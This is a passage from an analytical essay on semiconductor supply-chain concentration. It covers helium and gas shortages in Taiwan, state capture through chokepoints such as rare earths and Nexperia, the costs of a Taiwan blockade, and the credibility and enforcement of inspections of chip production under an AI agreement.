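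The 88 percent figure probably understates Taiwan's dependence on Qatari helium, because it covers a group of gases that customs officials count together. Qatar's sales in this group are almost entirely helium, while neon, krypton and xenon come from other countries. If Taiwan imported 100 units of these gases, made up of 88 units of Qatari helium, 8 of other helium and 4 of neon, Qatar's share of the helium alone would be 88/96, or 92 percent.

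The 30 percent figure must therefore measure something else. It includes domestic sources, and it may be older, since Qatar's share of the customs group was only 46 percent in 2021. It may also count helium by the seller's nationality. American and European gas companies sell Qatari helium, so a chipmaker can have several suppliers whose gas all comes from Ras Laffan. TSMC could therefore buy from multiple suppliers, as it says, and still depend very heavily on Qatar. The customs figure is the best guide to where the gas came from, and Taiwan was probably more exposed than South Korea.

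The disagreement matters less for explaining what happened next. The table gives each buyer's time to survive (its stock divided by the share of supply lost). The calculation uses the stocks as reported, with nine weeks for TSMC, and assumes the companies found no replacement for Qatari helium.

| Buyer | Share from Qatar | Stock | Stock runs out after | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean chipmakers | 64.7% | 26 weeks | 40 weeks | Early December 2026 |
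| TSMC | 88% | 9 weeks | 10 weeks | Early May 2026 |
| TSMC | Two thirds | 9 weeks | 13 to 14 weeks | Early June 2026 |
| TSMC | 30% | 9 weeks | 30 weeks | Late September 2026 |

South Korea's chipmakers could, in principle, have got through most of 2026 on their stocks. TSMC could not have done so under any of the three estimates, unless its stock was much larger than reported. It must have found helium elsewhere, used less helium, or both.

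### Nine months without Qatar

On 17 March, the credit rating agency Fitch warned that if the disruption outlasted stocks, which could happen after about six weeks, chipmakers might have to reschedule production or favour their most valuable products. The consultant Phil Kornbluth thought even a partial restart in Qatar within six weeks was highly unlikely. In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, an analysis for TechInsights, Hutcheson (2026) instead expected almost no effect on chip sales.

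Chipmakers started with two advantages over other helium users. In a shortage, gas companies usually supply chipmakers first and cut deliveries to other customers, according to Kornbluth. Chipmakers can also afford large price increases. Fitch puts helium at 0.5 to 1 percent of their production costs, so even a rise from $500 to $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, which some analysts feared, would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to those costs. Increases in long-term contracts were smaller. Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, Nippon Sanso, announced an average rise of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

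Recycling also helped, though probably less than some figures suggest. Fitch says leading fabs can recycle 80 to 90 percent of their helium, but Samsung expected to cut its total use by about 18.6 percent a year if it extended its recycling system to every production line. Fitch's figure may be the share recovered from the helium that reaches a recycling system, which is only part of what a fab uses.

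The biggest change was where the helium came from. By mid-July, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). It supplied nearly 60 percent of Taiwan's helium in the first half of 2026 (SETN, *美將氦氣列為關鍵材料 恐收緊出口！台灣「1技術」免驚*).

That average includes two months before the war. If the American share in January and February was 12 percent, the most that Hsiao's figure for Qatar allows, and Taiwan imported the same amount each month, then the share from March to June was

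(6 × 60 − 2 × 12)/4 = 84 percent

A starting figure of 30 percent, which TrendForce reports for the United States, gives 75 percent. Both are rough estimates, but they suggest that Taiwan came to rely on American helium almost as heavily as it had relied on Qatar's.

Governments meanwhile began to protect their own supplies. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. It probably had little direct effect on world supply, because China still imports much of its helium and can make only about 1.2 million cubic metres of the purest grade a year, less than 1 percent of world helium production.

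In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the listing makes more federal finance available to producers and brings closer government monitoring. The listing does not restrict exports, although SETN reported concern in Taiwan that restrictions might follow. The United States used to have a federal helium reserve for shortages like this one, but finished selling it to the gas company Messer in 2024.

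*Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported on 31 July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production losses. That still seems to be true. In early November, with about 30 percent of the world's helium supply still cut off, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The clearest sign of strain was at a much smaller company, Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, where one of three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

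Memory chips were already so scarce in 2026 that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a manufacturer had lost 1 or 2 percent of its output for lack of helium. Chipmakers have little reason to disclose such a loss. A large loss would be much harder to hide, and TSMC reported record profit in the third quarter.

### Eleven days of gas

The same war threatened Taiwan's electricity supply. Taiwan imports almost all its energy, and its last nuclear reactor closed in May 2025. Gas now generates more of its electricity than any other fuel. The government requires gas stocks of 11 days, rising to 14 by 2027, compared with about 30 days for coal and 90 for oil, according to Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026). A review of whether to restart a reactor had produced no decision by late November.

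Liquefied natural gas (LNG) has to be stored at about −160°C in large insulated tanks, so Taiwan keeps small stocks and depends on a ship arriving almost every day. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin told reporters in March that Taiwan received about 30 cargoes a month before the war, 10 of them from the Middle East (Taipei Times, 2026). With a third of deliveries gone and no replacements, an 11-day stock would last 33 days.

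Kung said Taiwan could fill the gap by asking suppliers such as the United States and Australia to deliver cargoes early, arranging exchanges with Japan or South Korea, or buying at higher prices on the spot market. He thought exchanges would be difficult because the whole region wanted the same gas. He kept a fourth option in reserve, which was to run coal-fired backup generators despite the effect on air quality.

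These measures appear to have worked. In April, Taiwan's premier said the government had arranged gas supplies through June. When the fighting spread to the Red Sea in July, the government brought forward its winter planning, but domestic supply remained stable, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026).

If gas had run short, fabs would probably have been among the last to lose power. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) notes that Taiwan's authorities have favoured strategic industries when electricity was tight, leaving households and less valuable manufacturers to bear more of the shortage. Its modelling suggests that a long shortage would eventually reduce chip production despite this protection.

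Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief executive until late 2024, considers the danger much greater. In July 2026 he said that a Chinese blockade could cut off Taiwan's energy, that a fab takes 90 days to restart after losing power, and that the economic damage would exceed that of the Great Depression. Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning on 19 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry cited the industry's record during earthquakes and the pandemic, varied fuel sources, and a reserve margin above 10 percent on 342 days of 2025.

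Both sides have an interest in the answer. Gelsinger had already used Taiwan's energy supply as an argument for moving chip production to the United States, and the ministry wants customers to keep buying from Taiwan.

Gelsinger's figure of 90 days seems too long for recovery from a brief power cut. After the 1999 earthquake, TSMC was close to normal output about a week after its power returned, though its fabs were simpler then. Samsung's fab in Austin took about six weeks to recover from the power cut of February 2021. Ninety days is more believable for a return to full output after a long shutdown in which machines went without power, clean air and maintenance.

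Most of the ministry's evidence does not show whether Taiwan could keep its power on if ships couldn't reach the island. A reserve margin is the spare generating capacity above demand, and it assumes that the power stations have fuel. A grid with a 20 percent margin can still fail when its gas tanks are empty. Taiwan's ports stayed open after the earthquakes and after the loss of Qatari gas in 2026. The ministry has good evidence that Taiwan can replace a supplier, but the new supplier's ships would also need to reach the island.

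### Two ways to read the escapes

Besides helium, Hutcheson looked at nine major disasters in the industry's history to argue that chipmakers adapt well. One of them removed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. In the twelve months after each disaster, chip sales were on average within 1 percent of their five-year moving average, and the number of chips sold was half a percent above its own.

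The moving average includes the months after each disaster, so it could hide a small part of a fall. If sales dropped by 10 percent for one year, a five-year average would fall by about 2 percent, leaving a gap of about 8 percent. A more serious weakness is that worldwide totals hide what happened to particular companies and products. The Renesas fire barely affected world chip sales, but it stopped production at car plants.

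The neon and helium shocks still support his view on output. In both cases the world lost a third to a half of its supply of a gas for which fabs have no practical substitute, and the fabs kept running. But both gases are a very small part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers could outbid almost anyone for what remained. Much of the shortage presumably moved to laboratories, hospitals and other users with less money or lower priority.

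On a pessimistic reading, each change of supplier left chipmakers dependent on another large supplier. South Korea bought about two thirds of its neon from China in 2021, and China's share grew after the Ukrainian plants closed. In 2026 Asian chipmakers replaced Qatari helium mostly with American helium, while Taiwan also turned to the United States for extra natural gas. An American export decision or a hurricane on the Gulf coast could now affect supplies of both helium and gas.

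The best evidence for this reading is Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium imports, which rose from 46 to 88 percent in the four years to 2025. Over the same period, the neon shock showed the industry the danger of relying on one source. Chipmakers learned to protect their neon supply but apparently did not apply the lesson to helium.

Recycling equipment, lasers that use less gas and POSCO's neon plant will still help in the next crisis. Switching from Qatari to American helium is faster and cheaper, and may well be an improvement, since American helium doesn't have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. But it works only while the United States has helium to spare. Before the war, the United States produced about 81 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres a year. Without American or Qatari helium, about 46 million would remain, some of it from Russia and China, which both restricted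 exports in 2026.

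## Who can capture a single source of chips

The loss of Qatar's helium was a side effect of a war, and nobody was using it to extract something from chipmakers. A government can also cut a supply on purpose, and the threat works better when customers have nowhere else to go. Using control of a supply in this way, against those who depend on it, is capture, and the term also covers control of the audit. Capture can take four forms:

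- **Seizure by force.** An army occupies a plant or blockades the island it stands on.
- **Pressure by the host state.** The government where the plant stands decides whom it may supply. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and suspended them within days when Pretoria asked for talks.
- **Pressure by an ally that controls tools or markets.** The American government owns no fab in Tainan, but the fabs there need American machines and American customers.
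- **Control of the audit.** Whoever runs the inspections can hide a finding, invent one, or use the customer records for something else.

This definition of capture does not depend on motive. Export controls that keep AI accelerators from the Chinese military are capture from a Chinese buyer's point of view, even though many people think the controls are justified.

### Watching a hub and cutting it off

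Political scientists call the general problem weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The idea comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), whose argument starts with the tendency of networks to grow hubs. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and the firms in the middle learn faster than the rest. TSMC's rise fits this pattern. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, and governments later find that they can use them for bargaining advantage.

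A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every prisoner. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks, in both ways. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT records after the September 11 attacks to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law.

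A government that can gather information from a hub cannot always cut others off from it, because that requires both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let the government use that authority. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States can make internet companies hand over information but has no domestic institutions for shutting other countries out of the internet.

The records an honest inspectorate would use to look for missing chips could also help a hostile government choose whom to threaten. Inspectors who record every die leaving Fab 18, and who buys it, also learn which buyers depend on the plant and how heavily. If they collect stock figures to complete a material balance, they know how soon each buyer would run out. The records are valuable for both purposes because buyers can't get the chips elsewhere.

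Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected countries to depend on each other, and to do so more equally over time, which would make such threats less useful. Farrell and Newman's cases are about messages, which a government can block for one bank with little harm to itself. Physical goods are harder to use this way because buyers hold stocks, traders resell, and the seller loses income. How far Farrell and Newman's theory applies to chips therefore has to be judged from what happened when governments cut off physical supplies.

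### What a captor needs

The argument that concentration invites capture has three premises:

1. Control of the site gives control of its output.
2. The captor can keep the site running, or gains by stopping it.
3. The victims cannot replace the output before they must yield.

The last premise depends on what the captor is asking for. Roughly,

cost of refusing = weekly loss × (weeks to replace the supply − weeks of stock)

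Suppose a country would lose $1 billion a week without a part, needs 14 weeks to find another source and has 4 weeks of stock. Refusing the captor's demand would leave it without the part for 10 weeks and cost it $10 billion, so it has a reason to accept any demand that costs less and resist any that costs more. Real governments probably resist more often than this suggests, since giving in once invites further demands. The captor loses sales too, so it should prefer short confrontations about small demands.

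### Rare earths, 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in products such as strong magnets. China produced 97 percent of the world's supply early this century, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014). On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the trawler's captain. Traders then reported that shipments of rare earths from China to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain on 24 September, and shipments recovered by about late November.

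It's hard to say how much the rare earths had to do with it. Beijing denied an embargo, it had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer, and it was also pressuring Japan in other ways, including by arresting four Japanese company employees. *Politics, Markets, and Rare Commodities*, which uses a statistical model to separate the alleged sanctions from the quotas, treats the episode as an economically costly signal that showed China's leverage but also pushed Japan to diversify. Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent by the late 2010s.

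China still refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). New mines have opened elsewhere, but the refining has mostly stayed in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' conclusion that market forces had quickly corrected the vulnerability, and that this kind of leverage might be fleeting, now looks too optimistic.

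Xi Jinping had meanwhile made it policy to increase foreign supply chains' dependence on China. Pottinger recounts in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that Xi called for this in a 2020 speech, as a deterrent against anyone who might cut off China's own supplies. In April 2025, days after the United States announced large new tariffs, China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan. In June the two governments reached a truce. China issued licences faster, and the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May.

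China announced much broader rules in October 2025. They covered more elements and, for the first time, products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. They would also have required case-by-case approval of exports for making logic chips at 14 nm or below. After Xi met President Trump at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended one of its own export rules. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licence requirements for the original seven elements stayed in force throughout, as Global Rift points out. China therefore obtained concessions by suspending only its newest controls, which it can bring back in January.

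### Japan and South Korea, 2019

On 4 July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chemicals to South Korea: photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in lithography), hydrogen fluoride (for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (for displays). Earlier that year, Japan had supplied about 92, 44 and 94 percent of South Korea's imports of these chemicals, respectively. The Japanese government cited security concerns about how South Korea handled sensitive goods. Most observers connected the controls to South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had forced to work during the Second World War.

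Samsung and SK hynix kept producing despite Japan's export controls, which should have been devastating on market share alone. Japan approved its first photoresist licence in August, and Samsung obtained some photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. South Korean firms learned to purify more hydrogen fluoride themselves, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than four fifths between 2018 and 2020. Japanese suppliers lost customers, and some did not return.

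South Korea eventually moved towards Japan's position. In March 2023 a new president, who wanted better relations with Tokyo, announced that a South Korean foundation would pay the compensation, and Japan lifted the controls that month. By then the controls were nearly four years old, and the supply of the chemicals had long since stopped being an emergency. Japan could stop exports from the plants it controlled, but South Korea found replacements before it had to yield.

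### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, sells more than 110 billion parts a year, mostly simple ones such as diodes and transistors. It had only about 5 percent of the car market for such parts by revenue, but a far larger share by number of pieces, according to S&P Global (2025). It made wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent most of them to Asia for packaging. About 70 percent of its shipments came from one packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

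The American government unintentionally helped start the dispute. Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, had recommended in 2023 that the United States extend its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. On 29 September 2025 it did, with a rule covering any company at least half owned by a listed one. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on the list, so Nexperia faced the same restrictions.

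The next day the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The minister alleged that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving money and technology abroad. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia Warns of China chip risks; German auto industry responds* (2025). On 7 October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

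Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a Mexican plant and put the cost of the shortage at ¥150 billion (about $1 billion), according to EVMagz. Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) reports that Honda also cut its yearly sales forecast from 3.62 million vehicles to 3.34 million. About 165,000 of the 280,000 vehicles cut from the forecast were in Asia, where Honda blamed weak demand, so the chip shortage probably accounts for at most the other 115,000.

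The United States then suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China agreed to let exports resume. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order as a constructive step, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). But the court's measures stayed in place, and Wingtech did not regain control of its company.

The Nexperia dispute is good evidence that whoever controls a site controls its output. The Dutch side had a ministerial order, a court ruling and the votes attached to the shares, but none of these got any chips out of Dongguan. The dispute also suggests that a captor may struggle to keep a plant running. Nexperia's head office suspended wafer deliveries to Dongguan in late October 2025, saying the Chinese unit had refused to pay, and the packaging plant there ran short of wafers.

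Nexperia's Chinese unit took most of a year to find substitute wafers. Its chief executive claimed that it reached mass production with new Chinese wafers in less than 11 months, according to Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, a report in state media. Yicai Global reports that the unit had reached only "risk production" in July and August 2026, meaning early production before a process is fully proven. Competitors apparently took some of its customers in the meantime. Nexperia's head office is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

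By November 2026, two court systems each governed half of Nexperia. The Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the search for new investors or face fines of up to €300 million, and Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

Nexperia's head office also lost control of the audit at its Dongguan plant. In *Update on company developments* (2025), it announced that it could not guarantee the authenticity or quality of anything the plant had delivered since 13 October. The diodes may have been good, but the people who used to certify them no longer had access to the plant, and those who had access answered to the other side. A year later, the head office was still asking its Chinese subsidiaries for financial data and getting no substantive answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China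 financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

| Case | Captor's share | Effect on buyers | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Japan, 2010 | 97% of world production | About two months of reduced shipments | Japan, perhaps for other reasons |
| Japan and South Korea, 2019 | 44% to 94% of South Korea's imports | Delays, but no long stoppage | South Korea, after nearly four years |
| China and the United States, 2025 | Over 90% of refining | Some car plants stopped briefly | Both, with China keeping its older controls |
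| Nexperia, 2025 | About 70% of one company's shipments | Carmakers cut production | All three governments in part |

The captor won concessions quickly when it demanded something small, such as the suspension of a rule a few weeks old. No government in these cases gave up anything it considered vital. Four cases are weak evidence, especially since threats that succeed in private go unrecorded, but they are consistent with the idea that the size of the demand matters about as much as the captor's market share.

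### Could China use a captured fab?

China has the forces to attack or blockade Taiwan, so it might gain control of the sites, but it is much more doubtful that it could run them. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that a conqueror can use an oil field, as Japan did in Indonesia in the Second World War, but a TSMC fab stops being useful when its suppliers leave. The fab depends on Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. They write that the incentives would favour an invasion if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone.

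TSMC's former chairman, Mark Liu, made a similar point in 2022, when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable because they need constant contact with suppliers abroad. The fabs also need their own engineers, who could flee, refuse to work or work badly. Replacing Dongguan's wafers took most of a year even with a willing staff, a friendly government and a product that many Chinese companies know how to make, and a captured 3 nm fab would have none of these advantages.

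An invader who seized Taiwan's fabs might be unable to run the equipment. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines in Taiwan remotely, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this. Neither company has explained how it would work. If the machines stop when they receive a signal, an invader could block it by cutting the fab's connections first. If they need regular permission to keep running, cutting the connections would disable them, but so would a damaged undersea cable in peacetime. A switch meant to keep an invader from using the machines also gives whoever controls it a way to pressure Taiwan, which is another form of capture.

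All this applies mainly to the leading edge. Taiwan's older fabs use processes and equipment that Chinese companies know well, and China could probably get some of them running again if the buildings survived. Even after a peaceful takeover, the advanced fabs might lose their suppliers. Bloomberg Economics (2026) suggests that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took control of the island's chip industry.

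A captor that cannot run a plant may still gain by stopping it. China already has little access to TSMC's best AI chips, whereas almost every American AI company depends on them. Destroying or isolating the fabs would hurt American AI development more than Chinese, and someone in Beijing who believed that AI would decide the balance of power might find this attractive. Nothing public shows that Chinese leaders reason this way, but an invader's inability to operate the fabs would not rule out this motive.

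### The silicon shield

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is known as the silicon shield, a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000. If China attacked, it would lose chips it needs, and the United States has a strong reason to prevent an attack. Pham and Scholten defend a revised version. They found that trade still deters military conflict, but that what countries trade matters more than how much. Russia could sell its oil elsewhere after it invaded Ukraine, whereas only one company sells EUV machines. They therefore attribute the deterrence to the whole network of suppliers behind TSMC, which they call a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of overlapping shields.

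Proponents of this argument mention its weak point themselves. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued that dependence keeps the peace only if leaders expect trade to continue. A country that expects to be cut off anyway has less to lose by fighting. American controls have pushed China towards that position, and TSMC's halt to some Chinese orders in November 2026 pushed it further. Pottinger wanted to restrict the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad so that China would stay dependent on foreign technology. That dependence deters an attack only if China still receives something valuable that the attack would end.

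Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that dependence on Taiwan's chips could pull the United States into a war. Some people in Taiwan fear the opposite, that the United States will care less about the island once enough leading-edge chips come from Arizona. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded, to make the island less valuable to China. That threat would help only if China wanted the fabs, and carrying it out would serve China's aims if it wanted them gone.

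The shield probably makes an attack more damaging to the attacker, but it doesn't come close to ruling one out. Unification was a central aim of the Chinese government long before TSMC existed, and Russia went to war in 2022 despite very large economic costs.

### What a war or blockade would cost

In the most detailed recent estimate, published in February 2026, Bloomberg Economics put the first-year cost of a war between China and the United States at $10.6 trillion. Its figure for a complete blockade is about $5.9 trillion at the same size of world economy (10.6 × 5.3/9.6).

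| First-year effect | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| China's GDP | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States' GDP | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% |
| Output of advanced electronics | −75% outside China | −60% |
| Output of cars and other users of older chips | −65% outside China | −30% |

These results depend heavily on a few assumptions:

- Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones, based on 2024 data.
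- A factory that loses 60 percent of its chips loses 60 percent of its output. This is the fixed recipe that fitted the months after the 2011 earthquake fairly well, but it is probably too pessimistic for a whole year, when firms have time to redesign.
- The war or blockade lasts a year. The economists chose this to make scenarios comparable, and they think a few months is plausible for a war and that a blockade would end much sooner.
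- In a war, all trade between China and the United States stops, and American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods.

Other assumptions make the figures too low. The model leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, which, after the events of 2025, seems almost certain in a war. It also doesn't fully account for a fall in AI share prices. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15 percent of world GDP. A one-year figure also leaves out most of the damage from a destroyed fab.

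The same economists' later estimate, from June 2026, is slightly lower, at more than 8 percent of world GDP and a loss of about $2 trillion for the European Union, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). Germany's economy would shrink by around 14 percent and France's by 6.5 percent, according to The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU*.

In 2023 the Institute for Economics and Peace estimated a much smaller loss from a blockade, $2.7 trillion or 2.8 percent of world GDP. Almost 60 percent of that loss would fall on China and Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported. In Bloomberg Economics' newer estimate, those two economies bear only about a third of the loss, assuming China's economy is worth roughly $20 trillion and Taiwan's $0.9 trillion. How the loss is distributed matters as much for deterrence as the total. Even in Bloomberg's estimate, a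 blockade would cost China a far larger share of its GDP than it would cost the United States.

A shorter crisis would cost less. In one scenario in Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, Chinese ships try to quarantine Taiwan's main ports for several weeks while American warships escort merchant vessels through. Chip buyers might have enough stock to last that long.

So China seems unlikely to make much money from a blockade, but it could plausibly use one to put pressure on Taiwan. Taiwan has 11 days of gas in storage, so it could run short of electricity long before its customers ran out of chips, and it might have to yield first. But China would be demanding unification, which is about as large a concession as a government can make, so Taiwan might hold out through hardship that would have quickly settled any of the trade disputes.

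### American pressure on TSMC

The United States influences TSMC in three ways, and only some of them amount to capture.

Export rules clearly let the United States capture a single source of chips. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a company in any country needs American permission to sell certain buyers a product made with American tools, software or designs. Every TSMC fab contains American machines, so American officials can decide whom TSMC serves without owning a share in it. They used this power against Huawei in 2020, and the November 2026 rule affected designers across China. The United States can enforce the ban and wants the sales to stop, and the Chinese customers have no equally good foundry to go to. Taiwan has cooperated, and added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its own control list in 2025. Pottinger, who favours such controls, concedes that they tend to delay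 an opponent's progress more than prevent it.

Tariffs are a less clear case. After President Trump threatened to tax imported chips, TSMC added $100 billion to its American investment plans in March 2025. Under a January 2026 trade agreement, a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States may import up to two and a half times the plant's planned capacity free of the special chip tariffs during construction. About three quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers, so it can't find another market of that size. The US government is using its control of that market to move part of chip production out of Taiwan, which relies on TSMC for income and perhaps for protection. That fits the definition of capture reasonably well, though American buyers may well end up with a safer supply.

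Subsidies mostly don't count as capture. TSMC could have refused its $6.6 billion in American grants and been no worse off than before. The grants limit its expansion of advanced capacity in China for ten years, but TSMC agreed to that condition in exchange for money.

Washington can't easily threaten to cut TSMC off from American tools, because that would stop Nvidia's supply too. American power over TSMC therefore works much better for excluding a third party than for punishing TSMC itself.

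### Whose inspectors would a rival believe?

Suppose a team of inspectors at Fab 18 monitors the machines with cameras, numbers every die, and watches the scrap being destroyed. At the end of the quarter, the team reports that every chip is accounted for. China suspects that some accelerators are going to a secret American military project and has to decide whether to believe the report. The versions of this scenario differ only in who employs the inspectors.

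Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that chips are missing. The inspectors overlook a real diversion 5 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. China also has a view about how likely the employer is to suppress a discovery. A false clean report can come from either cause, so

chance of a false clean report = 0.05 + 0.95 × chance of suppression

and if that chance is m, China's remaining suspicion after a clean report is m/(1 + m). The chances of suppression below are invented.

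| Inspectors answer to | Chance of suppression, in China's view | China's suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 80% | 45% |
| Taiwan | 60% | 38% |
| An international body | 10% | 13% |

A clean report from Washington barely reduces China's suspicion, and better instruments would hardly help. If the inspectors missed only 1 percent of diversions, China's suspicion would still be between 44 and 45 percent, because it distrusts the inspectors' employer rather than their equipment. A clean report from Taiwan would be only slightly more convincing, since Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and China would expect it to do what Washington asked.

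China would have good reason to believe American inspectors if they reported that chips had gone missing on their way to an American agency, because the report would go against their own government's interest. But a partisan inspectorate is least likely to publish the embarrassing reports that a rival can trust.

An international body does best in the table only because China expects it to be honest, and there are some historical reasons to doubt that it would be. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Accurate findings may not be believed either. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. There was no such programme, but the United States still invaded.

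Taiwan's status would also complicate inspections. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and might refuse to recognise any agreement that Taipei signed as a government. It could also insist that China, as the sovereign, approve the inspectors.

China might prefer to send its own inspectors as part of a joint team, as the Americans and Soviets did at each other's missile plants, so that it wouldn't have to trust anyone else's report. But its inspectors would see TSMC's customer records, which would be useful to a government planning a blockade. The joint team could show them only totals and numbered dies, and leave the customers' names with a third party. China would then have to trust the third party about where the chips went.

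## Whether an inspector can afford to close the only plant

The audit argument finally depends on someone acting when inspectors find a discrepancy. Without that, even inspectors whom every government trusts achieve little. The strongest action is to stop the plant. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt in chip production as the last resort of an agreement on AI, and think it feasible because so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist. They are probably right that inspectors could reach all of them, but halting a few sites would remove most of the world's supply, and governments that depend on it might not allow that.

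### What the threat is worth

In the earlier shortfall example, a 12-week stoppage left users short by 0.8 weeks of demand when the plant had 40 percent of supply, and by 6.8 weeks when it had 90 percent. If each missing week costs users $1 billion, a closure of that length costs them $0.8 billion in the first case and $6.8 billion in the second. Closing the plant to stop a violation that would do $3 billion of harm is therefore worthwhile only in the first case.

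The owner of the larger plant can do the same sum before deciding whether to cheat:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that inspectors act × size of the penalty

Suppose the owner would gain $100 million by diverting chips and lose $5 billion if inspectors closed the plant. Inspectors would detect the diversion 95 percent of the time, but the owner thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that they would then dare to close the plant. The expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.01 × $5 billion, or about $48 million, which is less than the gain. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to $50 million, so more accurate counting does little to deter an owner who doubts that inspectors would close the plant.

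### An isotope reactor and an Act of Parliament

In 2007 the NRU reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, made more than half of the world's medical isotopes, according to Physics World's *Canada replaces nuclear-safety chief* (2008). The most important was molybdenum-99, which decays into the substance that hospitals use for many scans. Its half-life is 66 hours, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Supply of Medical Radioisotopes* (2010). Only 2^(−168/66), or 17 percent, of a stock remains after a week, so hospitals could not have stored a month's supply.

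AECL, the state-owned company that ran the reactor, had planned to connect two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply that could survive an earthquake. The regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, renewed the reactor's licence in 2006, believing that AECL had finished its safety upgrades. On 5 November 2007 the commission's resident inspector read in an operating manual that the pumps were not connected.

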